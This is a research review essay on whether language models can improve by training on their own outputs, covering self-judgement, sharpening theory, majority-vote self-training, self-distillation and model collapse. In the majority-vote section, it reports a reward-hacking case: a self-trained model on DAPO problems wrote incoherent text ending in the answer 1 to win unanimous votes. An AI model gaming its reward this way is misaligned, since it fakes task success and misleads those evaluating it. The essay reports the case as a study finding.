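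Changing the temperature or truncation adds only a few lines to the program that runs m, so the data that Apple's researchers made this way contained very little structure that was new to the Qwen model that wrote it. But training on that data made the model much better at solving problems on the first attempt. A large gain in accuracy does not have to come from new structure, and this one looks much more like elicitation.

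To give a model something new to learn from its own outputs, the developer has to use more computation to produce the training text than the model will use when it answers. Suppose a model cannot multiply 347 by 286 in one step, but reaches 99,242 by writing out three partial products. The developer can then train it to give the answer directly. An observer with enough time could get the same answers from a short program that tells the original model to write out its working, so the answers add no information for that observer. That program is too slow for an observer with time for only one step, who can therefore learn something from the answers, either separate facts or a faster way to multiply.

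Repeated rounds of training could in principle multiply the amount of computation that a single step can match. If each round let one step match what had previously taken 800, three rounds would let it match 800³, or 512 million. Real training falls short of this, and each round helps only if the extra computation leads to better answers. AlphaZero had a great advantage because the rules of chess let it simulate every move exactly and score every finished game correctly. A language model that reasons for longer can build on an early mistake, and a vote among its samples can favour a wrong answer. The R-Zero loop, which relied on such votes, eventually stopped producing gains.

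### The reply from unlimited computing power

The no-new-information argument holds for an observer with unlimited computing power, which no developer has. Such an observer could work out the final weights from the starting weights, the training code and the random seed, so seeing the final weights would tell them nothing new. The same is true of AlphaZero's weights.

The argument still sets a limit for real learners, because usable information cannot exceed Shannon information as long as an observer can correctly predict the overall frequencies of Y. It therefore applies fully to facts that nothing in the model implies, such as the gender of a new French noun, but is much weaker for conclusions that follow from what the model already contains but take a lot of computation to reach.

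Li and colleagues claim more than the theorem supports when they write that synthetic data improves a model only if an outside signal adds information about the task. AlphaZero's loop does include an outside signal, since the rules determine the result of every game. But the rules take only a few hundred bytes to state, and the program had all of them before its first game. Whether we count the rules as already known or as new information supplied at the start, the results of the games added no further Shannon information about the best moves. Yet the program kept improving for hours.

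Li and Liu's definition of capability creation handles this case better, because it is based on what a system can do within a practical budget. AlphaZero started training with the same rules and search it had at the end, but its network was random and it played far below Stockfish's level. To play as well without training, it would have needed a vastly larger search for every move, so self-play gave it a new ability on any realistic budget.

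## Can a model improve by judging its own answers?

AlphaZero could score its games using the rules of chess, but a language model usually has no comparable way to check a proof or summary it has written. It can, however, reread its answer and judge whether it looks right. If the model judges answers better than it writes them, it can use its judgments to select training data that is better than its ordinary samples. These judgments come from the same weights as the answers, so they add no Shannon information. They can help only by using something the model can work out when reading an answer but fails to use when writing one.

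### When checking is easier than answering

Checking a completed sudoku takes much less time than solving one. Computer scientists widely believe that for a large class of problems, a fast program can check a proposed solution but no fast program can find one.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured whether language models have this advantage with their own answers. Let J(f) be the average score of model f's answers, and let f′ be the distribution that remains after the model has judged its samples and discarded the ones it rates poorly. The generation-verification gap is

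gap(f) = J(f′) − J(f)

Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time and, as a judge, accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the kept answers are right, a gap of 24 points over the original 40%. The filter helps despite the judge's many mistakes because the judge accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Fine-tuning on the kept answers raises accuracy by at least this gap, minus whatever the new model loses by imitating them imperfectly.

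Song and colleagues had base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families each write 128 answers to every question and then judge them all. On mathematics problems, the smallest models solved some of the problems, but with nearly every method of judging they had a gap of zero or less, meaning that using their own judgments to select answers did not improve accuracy. With some methods, the gap as a share of the improvement still possible grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining. When one model judged another's answers, the gap was larger if the judge was stronger and smaller if the model writing the answers was stronger, since a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot.

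The table gives results for Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions and on 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Model size | Facts: accuracy | Facts: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

On factual questions, judging their own answers hardly helped models of any size. A model that doesn't know who wrote a book can't tell whether its guess is right. The sudoku results are more surprising. Checking a filled grid is easy in principle, but only the largest models gained from judging their answers, which suggests that an easy check doesn't help a model that hasn't learned to carry it out. Song and colleagues suspect that pretraining text contains a lot of checked mathematics and very little checked sudoku.

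### Moving probability toward the preferred response

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, developed a theory of what a model can gain from its own judgement. The judgement takes the form of a self-reward r(y | x), a score for response y that depends only on the starting model p₀. Sharpening is any training that moves probability toward the responses with the highest self-reward. The theorems use the simplest candidate, the log-probability of the whole response:

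r(y | x) = log p₀(y | x)

Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most likely one can be extremely hard, because the model writes one token at a time and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. A model may therefore need training to produce its own most likely response.

Suppose a response begins with token A, which has probability 0.6, or token B, which has probability 0.4. Ten continuations are equally likely after A, so each of those responses has probability 0.06. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9, so that response has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, starts with A and misses the most likely response. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most likely response once that response's probability is above one half, so training does not have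 to raise that probability to one.

They study two ways of getting there. In best-of-N fine-tuning, the model writes N responses to each prompt, and supervised fine-tuning uses only the one with the highest self-reward. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which maximizes the average self-reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. Its ideal result is a tilted version of the starting distribution:

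p_β(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) × exp( r(y | x) / β )

The sign ∝ means that the right side must be rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. When the self-reward is the log-probability, the right side becomes p₀(y | x) raised to the power 1 + 1/β, so a smaller β concentrates more probability on the responses that were already most likely. Setting β = 1 squares every response's probability before rescaling, and the probability of the response that starts with B rises from 0.36 to about 0.78.

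Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.5 also squares probabilities, but one token at a time. That makes the opening token B rarer, so the probability of the same response falls from 0.36 to about 0.30. Sharpening whole responses can therefore find answers that a lower temperature makes less likely.

### Coverage

A model can't select a response it never samples. With 50 samples, a response with probability 0.05 appears at least once about 92% of the time, while one with probability 0.0001 appears about 0.5% of the time. Reaching 92% for the rarer response would take about 25,600 samples.

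Huang and colleagues summarize this difficulty in a coverage coefficient. Let y*(x) be the likeliest response to prompt x. Then

C = average over prompts of 1 / p₀(y*(x) | x)

The quantity inside the average is the expected number of samples needed to draw the most likely response. It is 20 when that response has a probability of 0.05 and 10,000 when the probability is 0.0001. If half the prompts are of each kind, C is 5,010, and nearly all of it comes from the harder prompts, where the probability is 0.0001.

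The main theorems concern m, the total number of samples over all prompts. Let ε be the share of prompts on which the trained model may fail, and |Π| the number of different models that training could produce. For the worst such set of models, any method that only draws samples and reads off their probabilities needs at least on the order of

C × log|Π| / ( ε² × (1 + log(C/ε)) )

samples. Best-of-N fine-tuning needs at most on the order of

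C × log(|Π|/ρ) × log(1/δ) / ( δ × ε² )

where δ is the probability that the trained model may still give to other responses and ρ is the chance that the whole procedure fails. For a fixed δ, the two expressions agree apart from logarithmic factors, so in the worst case no method of this kind can do much better than best-of-N with a fixed number of samples per prompt. Doubling C roughly doubles the samples required, and halving ε roughly quadruples them.

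Two methods can loosen the limit. Drawing more samples only for the prompts that need them reduces the factor 1/ε² to 1/ε. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid the dependence on C altogether, but only when the set of possible models has a helpful structure. Huang and colleagues work this out for a linear model, which is far simpler than a neural network.

These results imply that best-of-N fine-tuning is close to pure elicitation. On every training prompt, the response the model learns to give was already among its N samples, so it was within reach under Li and Liu's definition for a budget of N. The gains from fine-tuning might still carry over to harder prompts where the starting model almost never succeeds, but the theorems do not cover that case because they assume that training and test prompts come from the same source.

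### When the likeliest answer is wrong

The theory doesn't require the response with the highest self-reward to be correct. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.5, the right answer with probability 0.3 and another wrong answer with probability 0.2. Before training, a set of 20 samples contains the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But if the model keeps only the most likely of the 20 answers, it almost always keeps the more common wrong one. After enough training on these answers, the right answer practically disappears from the model's samples, and later rounds can't bring it back because they start from the sharpened model.

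Something like this seems to have happened when Song and colleagues repeated their loop on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k rose when k was small and fell when k was large. The model became more reliable on average, but it could no longer solve some problems even with many attempts. The researchers suggest that it could not recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. Part of the early gain came from learning to put answers in the required format, which is why the two smaller models improved by more than the gap after one round.

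A model's probabilities are a fairly good guide to whether its answers are correct. Huang and colleagues had seven models answer questions in mathematics, logic and science, and for each question picked the response to which the model assigned the highest probability, out of up to 50 samples. This was more accurate than ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, and often more accurate than greedy decoding. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples.

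In some cases, though, accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. One cause was that some models were too weak at the task for their probabilities to be informative. Another was that short responses tend to score higher, because each added token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one. On GSM8K, this led OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to pick answers with too little reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by the length usually worked better, as did taking the most common final answer.

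Huang and colleagues also found that 50 samples nearly always included a correct answer, which they take as a sign of good coverage. This is weak evidence for several of their tasks, because 50 random guesses on a yes-or-no or four-option question would also nearly always include the correct answer.

### From fifty samples to one

Picking the best of 50 responses takes 50 times as much computation as generating one. Huang and colleagues therefore tested whether a model could do as well with a single response after being fine-tuned on the most likely of its own 50 responses to each prompt. They used Mistral-7B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini, both already tuned to follow instructions. The table compares single samples from the trained models with greedy decoding from the original ones. The gains are relative, so a 19% gain on an accuracy of 40% would raise it to about 48%.

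| Model | Task | Relative gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | MATH, competition problems | 19.2% ± 2.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | ProntoQA, logical deduction | 12.5% ± 1.1 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | GSM8K | 1.8% ± 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9% ± 5.6 |

The weights can thus store at least part of the benefit of picking from 50 samples, much as AlphaZero's network stored the results of its searches. But these four cases overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose combinations where picking from 50 samples had worked especially well and reported the best checkpoint from each training run. Mistral-7B's performance also dropped sharply at first and was recovering for about 90% of its training.

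### Why reinforcement learning helps without new information

The same puzzle arises when the judgements come from people. A developer can train a language model directly on human preferences between responses. Developers of leading models usually train a reward model to predict those preferences instead, then have the language model write new responses and reward it according to the reward model's scores. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data it learned from, and nobody has labelled the new responses.

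Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that in an idealized case, training a separate reward model and then using it to train the language model gains nothing over training the language model directly on the same preference data. A language model can itself serve as a reward model, by scoring a response with the sum of the log-probabilities it assigns to the response's tokens. If the separate reward model can represent exactly the same scores, and training always finds the optimum, both methods produce the same language model.

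In practice, the longer route through a reward model worked better than training directly on the preferences. The researchers trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarize Reddit posts, using the same starting model, preferences and optimizer for both routes. On the longer route, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and training favoured the top one over the bottom one. This gave a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than direct training. It also improved a model that had already trained directly on the same preferences.

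Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging answers well is often a simpler function than writing them well, and that networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. They compare the task to a maze, where checking that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall is simpler than knowing which way to turn at every junction. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to write answers that the simple judge scores highly. This limits the search to models that are best according to some simple judge, while direct training has to search among all models.

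If this is right, the advantage should vanish where judging is as hard as writing, and the researchers tested two such cases:

- Two-word summaries. There is so little to write that writing is hardly more complicated than judging. The longer route gained at most about one point.
- Summaries scored by ROUGE-L, the measure of overlap with a reference text. A perfect judge would have to contain the reference summary of every post, and a writer with that knowledge could simply copy it. The longer route gained nothing, although a second pass of direct training still raised the score slightly, so the model had not reached its ceiling.

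Swamy and colleagues also nearly tripled the number of posts for which the model wrote new summaries, and found almost no further gain. This is evidence against the idea that more self-generated text helps in itself. They present their explanation as the one they failed to refute, and all their experiments concern summaries. The training also relied on human preferences, which are an outside signal, so the results explain how a model can get more out of a fixed amount of outside information, not how it could improve without any.

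### Letting the majority decide

For problems with short answers, a vote among a model's own solutions can replace a reward model. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem. A solution received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one, and 0 otherwise. Voting works well when the wrong answers differ from one another. If 40% of the solutions reach the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong ones, the vote is nearly always right.

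At its peak, the method roughly doubled the model's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems it had not trained on. The method did about as well as reinforcement learning that used the correct answers when the training problems came from MATH or past papers of the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

But on DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,400 problems, accuracy rose just as fast at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. Training with correct answers kept improving the model, and the self-trained model's peak was only about 75% of the accuracy this finally reached. By step 1,200, the self-trained model was writing incoherent text followed by the answer 1, whatever the problem. This earned a perfect reward because all 32 solutions to each problem agreed. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without doing the task that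 the reward was meant to measure.

In the theory of sharpening, the scores come from the starting model and stay fixed. Here the model being trained also produces the votes, so training can raise the reward by changing them. Shafayat and colleagues prevented this by taking the votes once, from the starting model. Training then stayed stable, and accuracy was about as high as the peak reached with changing votes.

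Training on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems also prevented a collapse for three full passes through the data, even when the researchers identified the easy problems by the size of the majority, without using known answers. Another remedy was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, but that reintroduces an outside signal.

### Asking for several kinds of check

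A vote needs answers that a program can compare. *Self-Verified Distillation* has the model read each solution and judge it, which also works for computer code and longer explanations. In the best mathematics set-up, the model wrote eight solutions to every question and put each through three checks:

1. Consistency. The model sees only the solution and guesses what the question was, then compares its guess with the real question.
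2. Facts and logic. The model looks for false statements and faulty steps.
3. Correctness. The model decides whether the solution is right.

The model repeated every check five times, and a solution entered the training data only if it passed all fifteen.

A lenient judge can become very strict if it checks each solution repeatedly and keeps only those that pass every time. Suppose a single check passes 95% of right solutions and 70% of wrong ones. If half of the solutions are right, one check raises that share to only 58%. Fifteen independent checks would pass 46% of the right solutions and 0.5% of the wrong ones, so 99% of the survivors would be right. But repeated verdicts from one model are far from independent, because a mistake that the model consistently fails to detect can pass every check.

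The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, which its developers had already trained to reason.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, mathematics | 59.3% | 69.3% |
| HMMT 2025, mathematics | 39.3% | 46.0% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 50.8% | 60.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v5, programming | 45.1% | 49.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6, programming | 37.5% | 41.9% |

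The 16.7-point gain in mathematics reported in the abstract is the sum of the gains on two tests, and the average gain is 8.4 points. AIME 2026 has only 30 problems, so ten points there equal three problems. Average gains in mathematics were smaller for the 0.6-billion-parameter model (3.2 points) and the 8-billion-parameter model (4.6 points).

Replacing the three filtering checks with a single question about correctness, also asked five times, cut the average gain in mathematics from 8.4 points to 4.9. In programming, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse, unlike in Apple's experiment.

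The researchers also applied the same checks to the original models' answers at test time, without any training. This took up to 168 model calls per problem, compared with one for a trained model, but the trained models still did better in five of six comparisons. Despite its name, the loop was not completely closed, because the researchers used tests with known answers to choose which checkpoint to keep.

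### Labels that fit together

A model can also judge many items at once and look for the set of verdicts that makes the most sense as a whole. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave base models unlabelled items, such as a mathematics problem with a proposed solution, and searched for the labels that fit together best. The score for a set of labels D is

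U(D) = α × Σ log p( yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items ) − (number of contradictions)

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label yᵢ from the rest, and α sets its weight. On its own, the sum could favour giving every item the same label, since each label would then be perfectly predictable. The penalty discourages this because two different answers to one problem can't both be right.

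The search starts with about eight random labels. It then picks one item at a time, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, which helps it recover from poor early choices. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 base models after fine-tuning on labels from different sources. Reference labels are known to be correct, except for the chat responses, where individual human annotators provided them.

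| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this claim true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which chat response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

People scored only about 60% on the blog posts. On the other three tasks, the base models often did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues asked them directly for a verdict. The models must already have had usable concepts of truth and helpfulness that direct questions did not elicit.

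In a further test, the researchers added random errors to correct labels until they were as inaccurate as the model's own. Models learned less from these labels than from the model's own. The errors in a model's own labels probably follow its understanding of the task, which makes the labels easier to learn from. Training on them would then teach the model's own idea of what is true, including its misconceptions.

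*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why consistency can partly replace labels. Many rules fit a small number of known labels, so a large model can easily learn a bad one. Choosing the most coherent set of answers amounts to choosing the set with the shortest description under the pretrained model. This works well to the extent that the pretrained model reflects how the real data arose.

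Wen and colleagues built a task where a model does not improve by judging its own answers. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. Its labels were no more accurate than random guesses. The rule was simple, but the researchers had chosen it arbitrarily, so the model had no existing knowledge of it to draw on.

Wen and colleagues also tried the method on a commercial scale. The pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of responses according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. This assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, although another reward model did the grading rather than people. It did better on chat and safety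 and worse on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect that the human labels were better.

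## What happens when a model is trained on its own unchecked outputs?

Some researchers have trained a model on its own answers, right or wrong, without even having the model select the ones it prefers. One round of this can improve the model considerably, but many rounds without outside data or feedback tend to ruin it.

### Apple's programming experiment

Zhang and colleagues at Apple, who trained a Qwen model on its own unchecked answers to programming problems, call their method simple self-distillation. They tried it on six models that could already follow instructions. The table shows the models' scores on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, before and after training.

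| Model | Temperature for writing the training text | All problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 | 42.4% → 55.3% | 31.1% → 54.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 | 34.0% → 41.5% | 16.5% → 34.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2 | 69.1% → 74.4% | 73.7% → 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | 12.7% → 16.2% | 0.8% → 3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 | 54.5% → 57.8% | 45.8% → 53.1% |
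| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 | 66.1% → 68.2% | 59.7% → 65.8% |

The largest gain, 12.9 points, is about 17 problems. Zhang and colleagues also used this benchmark to search for good settings, so the figure may overstate the improvement. But the same model also rose from 45.8% to 54.3% on an older set of 374 problems, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

Zhang and colleagues could not get the same benefit by sampling differently from the original model, even though the method changes only how the model samples its training text. Across the many temperatures they tried, the original 30-billion-parameter Instruct model scored between 41.3% and 43.5%. On hard problems, the trained model's pass@5 was 19.4 points above the best they could get from the original.

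The smaller models got worse at some other tasks. Llama's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics problems fell from 4.7% to 0.3%, because it often answered with a block of code instead of a number. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on writing shell commands fell from 47.5% to 31.7%. The two 30-billion-parameter models changed little outside competitive programming.

### Locks and forks

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. A lock is a position where only one token is right, such as when a later line has to refer to a variable already named "mid". A fork is a position where several tokens are reasonable, such as when the program could continue with either a loop or a function that calls itself.

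Suppose the right token at a lock has probability 0.9 and ten wrong ones have 0.01 each. At a fork, three approaches have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the second solves the problem. Changing the temperature has these effects:

| Temperature | Right token at the lock | Working approach at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 7% |
| 1 | 90% | 20% |
| 2 | 49% | 28% |

A low temperature keeps the model accurate at locks but makes it try the same approach almost every time, while a high temperature varies the approach but causes more mistakes at locks. If training cut the probability of each wrong token at the lock to 0.0001, the right token would still have a probability of 91% at temperature 2, so the model could try different approaches at forks without making many mistakes at locks.

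The training loss shows how one setting can have both effects. At a given position, let S be the tokens that survive truncation when the model writes the training text at temperature T, and let K be the total probability that the model in training gives to S. Write p for that model's distribution restricted to S, p_T for the same distribution at temperature T, and q for the distribution that produced the training text. The loss at that position is then

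−log K + (1 − T) × H(p) + T × D_KL(q ‖ p_T) + a constant

H is the Rényi entropy of order 1/T, a measure of spread that gives unlikely tokens more weight than Shannon entropy does when T is above 1. The first term is lowest when K is one, so training pushes the probability of the removed tokens toward zero. When T is above 1, the factor (1 − T) is negative, so the second term falls as probability spreads more evenly among the remaining tokens. The third term keeps the model close to its original preferences.

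At a lock, perhaps only one token remains after truncation, so there are no others to spread probability across, and training mostly removes the wrong tokens. At a fork, several remain, and training makes their probabilities more even. Sampling settings can't do this to an unchanged model because temperature, top-k and top-p, applied in any order, keep some number of top-ranked tokens and raise their probabilities to the same power at every position.

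The researchers also tested whether training on poor answers would still help. They had Qwen3-30B-Instruct write at temperature 2 with no truncation, which produced text that often became a jumble of languages. About 62% of the answers contained no usable code. Training on this text still raised the model's pass@1 from 42.4% to 48.1% and its pass@5 from 53.5% to 64.0%. These are the best results from many combinations of training length and temperature, but neighbouring combinations came within a point or two.

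The model is very unlikely to have learned programming from such text, but the theory of locks and forks doesn't fully explain this result either. With no truncation, K is always one, and a model that fitted its training text perfectly would behave exactly like the original at twice the temperature. So the gain must come from an imperfect fit, unless the original would have done equally well at a higher temperature that the researchers did not try.

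Other evidence points to the removal of unlikely tokens. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes text and a teacher model grades each token. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* attributes much of the benefit to suppressing unlikely tokens that the student happened to sample. A version that used the model's own uncertainty instead of a teacher raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score on AIME problems by 35 points and more than doubled its pass@32.

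Training can raise pass@32 just by reducing small error rates at locks, so a rise is not necessarily evidence of a new ability. Suppose a solution has 500 locks and the model goes wrong at each with probability 1%. A single attempt then succeeds 0.7% of the time, and at least one of 32 attempts succeeds 19% of the time. If training cuts the error rate to 0.1%, a single attempt succeeds 61% of the time, and at least one of 32 almost always does. On a budget of 32 samples, the model has gained a capability, even though it already preferred the right token at every step before training.

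### Text written without a prompt

The programming problems in Apple's experiment still indicated which skill the model should practise. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed this signal too in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*. They gave base models only the start-of-text marker and sampled what followed at temperatures of 0.75, 1 and 1.25, without truncation. They dropped texts under 50 tokens and removed overlaps with the benchmarks, then fine-tuned the model on 5 million tokens of the rest for 40 passes.

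Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small base model, got better at answering science questions and choosing sensible endings for short passages over the first 20 to 30 passes, and it kept those gains. Its programming score improved modestly at all three temperatures. On GSM8K, a math benchmark, training on text generated at temperature 1.25 produced a sharp early gain that then faded, while the lower temperatures produced smaller but steadier gains. Training on the same amount of ordinary public text did not help with mathematics and made the model steadily worse at programming.

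The same procedure largely failed with Llama-3.2-1B. The model did not improve in mathematics, and its programming score dropped substantially. It gained a little on multiple-choice tests of comprehension and knowledge, but training on ordinary text often worked as well or better.

The researchers then trained the small Qwen model on text from four different models. Its own text helped most, followed by text from these three:

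1. Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from the same generation.
2. Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from a later generation with different training.
3. Llama-3.2-1B, whose text often did harm.

Text from Qwen3-8B did not give the best results, even though it was the stronger model, so a model's strength alone does not explain how well its text works for training. Llama learned no more from the small Qwen model's text than from its own, so Qwen text was not better for every student either.

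Alemohammad and colleagues propose that a base model has useful abilities that its ordinary behaviour doesn't fully show, and that even weak training can bring them out if the text suits the model. They call this latent capability resurfacing. The Llama results fit this explanation well, because training can't bring out an ability that a model lacks. But two small models are weak evidence for a general rule, and Qwen models may be unusual. Alemohammad and colleagues cite earlier work in which a Qwen mathematics model improved greatly even when its rewards were random, while Llama and OLMo models did not.

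The researchers tested whether a model simply learns best from text it assigns high probability by measuring the average log-probability that the small Qwen model gave to each token. At temperature 1.25, its own text and Llama's scored almost the same (−9.10 and −9.01), but only training on its own text helped. If these are natural logarithms, as they usually are, a typical token had a probability of about 1 in 9,000, so both sets must have been close to gibberish. The early gain on GSM8K therefore resembles Apple's result at temperature 2, since neither model can have been learning from worked solutions.

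Another experiment used Pythia, a family of models whose pretraining dataset is public. Before and after training each model on its own text, the researchers gave it the first 50 tokens of each of 40,000 passages from that dataset and counted how many passages it could continue word for word.

| Model | Prose passages recalled | Code passages recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | about 184 → near 0 (−97%) | about 1,900 → 950 |
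| Pythia-6.9B | about 540 → 34 (−94%) | about 2,660 → 1,390 |

The paper's abstract gives the fall in recall as over 95%, but that is true only of the smaller model's recall of prose. At the learning rate that produced these falls, the larger model's scores on two reasoning benchmarks rose by about 2.5 and 1.5 points, while the smaller model's gains soon faded. At a rate ten times lower, the larger model's recall and reasoning scores hardly changed.

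Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that the models did not improve by rehearsing memorized text, since recall would then have risen. Their argument is convincing, but the result is less surprising than it may seem because the data processing inequality allows a closed loop to lose information. The models lost much of what they knew about their pretraining text while getting slightly better at using the rest. Fine-tuning on other text at the same learning rate might also have erased some of that knowledge.

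### Squaring the gains with a zero gradient

Training on a model's own samples doesn't push it in any direction on average, but only if the samples come from the current model at temperature 1, with no tokens excluded. Apple's recipe violates both the temperature and truncation conditions. In the loss formula, setting T to 1 and keeping every token removes the first two terms, and the third starts at its minimum.

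The no-prompt runs at temperature 1 come much closer to meeting the conditions, yet they too produced small gains. Besides the light filtering, they depart from the conditions in two ways. The researchers used a finite sample, and they fixed it in advance, so after the first update the text no longer comes from the current model. Unlimited text from the original model would pull the trained model back to where it started, but 40 passes through 5 million tokens pull it toward the chance patterns in that particular sample. Sampling noise also tends to lower a model's entropy, which may help a little if the model's most likely answers are usually right.

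Self-training can also work without a fixed dataset. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) describes a method in which the model writes a new batch of responses after each update and trains on all of them. The sampling temperature determines the direction in which training pushes the model. Across nine starting models and six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models beat the originals, even when the originals used the best temperature the researchers found for them.

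Finite samples can also do harm. In *On-Policy Distillation*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers to a broad set of chat prompts, sampled at temperature 1 with no other changes. Its score on a test of following precise instructions fell at every practical learning rate. They suggest that each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so each update shifts the model a little. The remaining answers then no longer match the model, and the errors build up.

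This explains why the model changed, and its starting point probably helps explain why it got worse. Qwen3-32B had already been trained extensively to follow instructions, so its weights were presumably close to a good setting for that test, and a random change from there usually lowers the score. A small base model is far from its best at mathematics, so a random change is about as likely to help as to hurt.

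Thinking Machines prevented this kind of drift by keeping a fixed copy of the model as the teacher. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and its own chat answers had lowered its score on the same test from 85% to 79%. The researchers then had the fine-tuned model write new answers while the original Qwen3-8B graded every token, and the score rose to 83%.

Temperature may partly explain why unfiltered training made Qwen3-4B worse at programming in *Self-Verified Distillation*. *Self-Verified Distillation* sampled at 0.8, while Apple used 1.1 to 1.6 for the Qwen models it trained. The lower temperature narrows the choice of next token even where several tokens are reasonable, as well as where only one is. Temperature can't be the whole explanation, since the Llama model Apple trained improved with text sampled at 0.8.

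A model trained on all of its outputs, without filtering, can still receive information from outside. *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3.5-4B attempt software tasks and explain what had gone right or wrong, then trained it only on the explanations, including those of failed attempts. Its success rate on a standard set of software problems rose from 44.2% to 49.2%. But the model had seen test results before it wrote the explanations, so they could contain information from those results.

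### Repeating the loop

If sampling settings drive the gains, repeating the training soon becomes a problem. When sampling isn't truncated and the model fits the sampled distribution perfectly, the temperatures of successive rounds multiply. Ten rounds at 0.8 would make the model behave like the original at 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, where it almost always picks the most likely token. Ten rounds at 1.5 would leave it writing nearly random text.

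*Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models* (Herel and Mikolov, 2024) reports the first kind of failure in GPT-2. The model repeatedly wrote a short text at temperature 0.8 and was then trained on it. After 100 updates, one run was repeating a sentence about a "final" software release, and by update 133 it had broken down completely. By then its loss on its own text was almost zero, while its loss on real text had risen. Collapse came sooner with higher learning rates and with larger models. The test was harsh because each update used a single sample, which maximizes the noise.

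The damage can be much harder to see when each round uses thousands of samples. *SPECTRUM* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran five rounds with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. In each round, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 291 problems and trained on all of them. The researchers then sampled 64 solutions to each of 500 other problems and counted how many different structures the correct programs had, ignoring superficial differences.

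| | Before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 37.9% | 41.5% |
| pass@64 | 72.0% | 70.4% |
| Different correct structures per problem | 12.8 | 8.5 |

The model became more reliable but lost a third of its variety, and with 64 attempts it solved eight fewer problems than before. We would expect this if training only made existing abilities more reliable. Neither pass@1 nor pass@k measures variety directly, because a model that solves a problem 40% of the time gets the same scores whether its correct solutions are all the same program or fifty different ones.

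Long and colleagues also tried five rounds with settings close to Apple's, which kept more of the variety but lowered pass@1 by 1.85 points. So Apple's recipe does not work for every model, at least when repeated, although each of these results comes from a single training run. Long and colleagues' method, SPECTRUM, temporarily adjusts the network while it generates the training text. SPECTRUM kept 90% of the variety and raised pass@1 to 40.3% and pass@64 to 72.6%. The adjustment relies on 50 reference solutions from outside the model.

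### Model collapse

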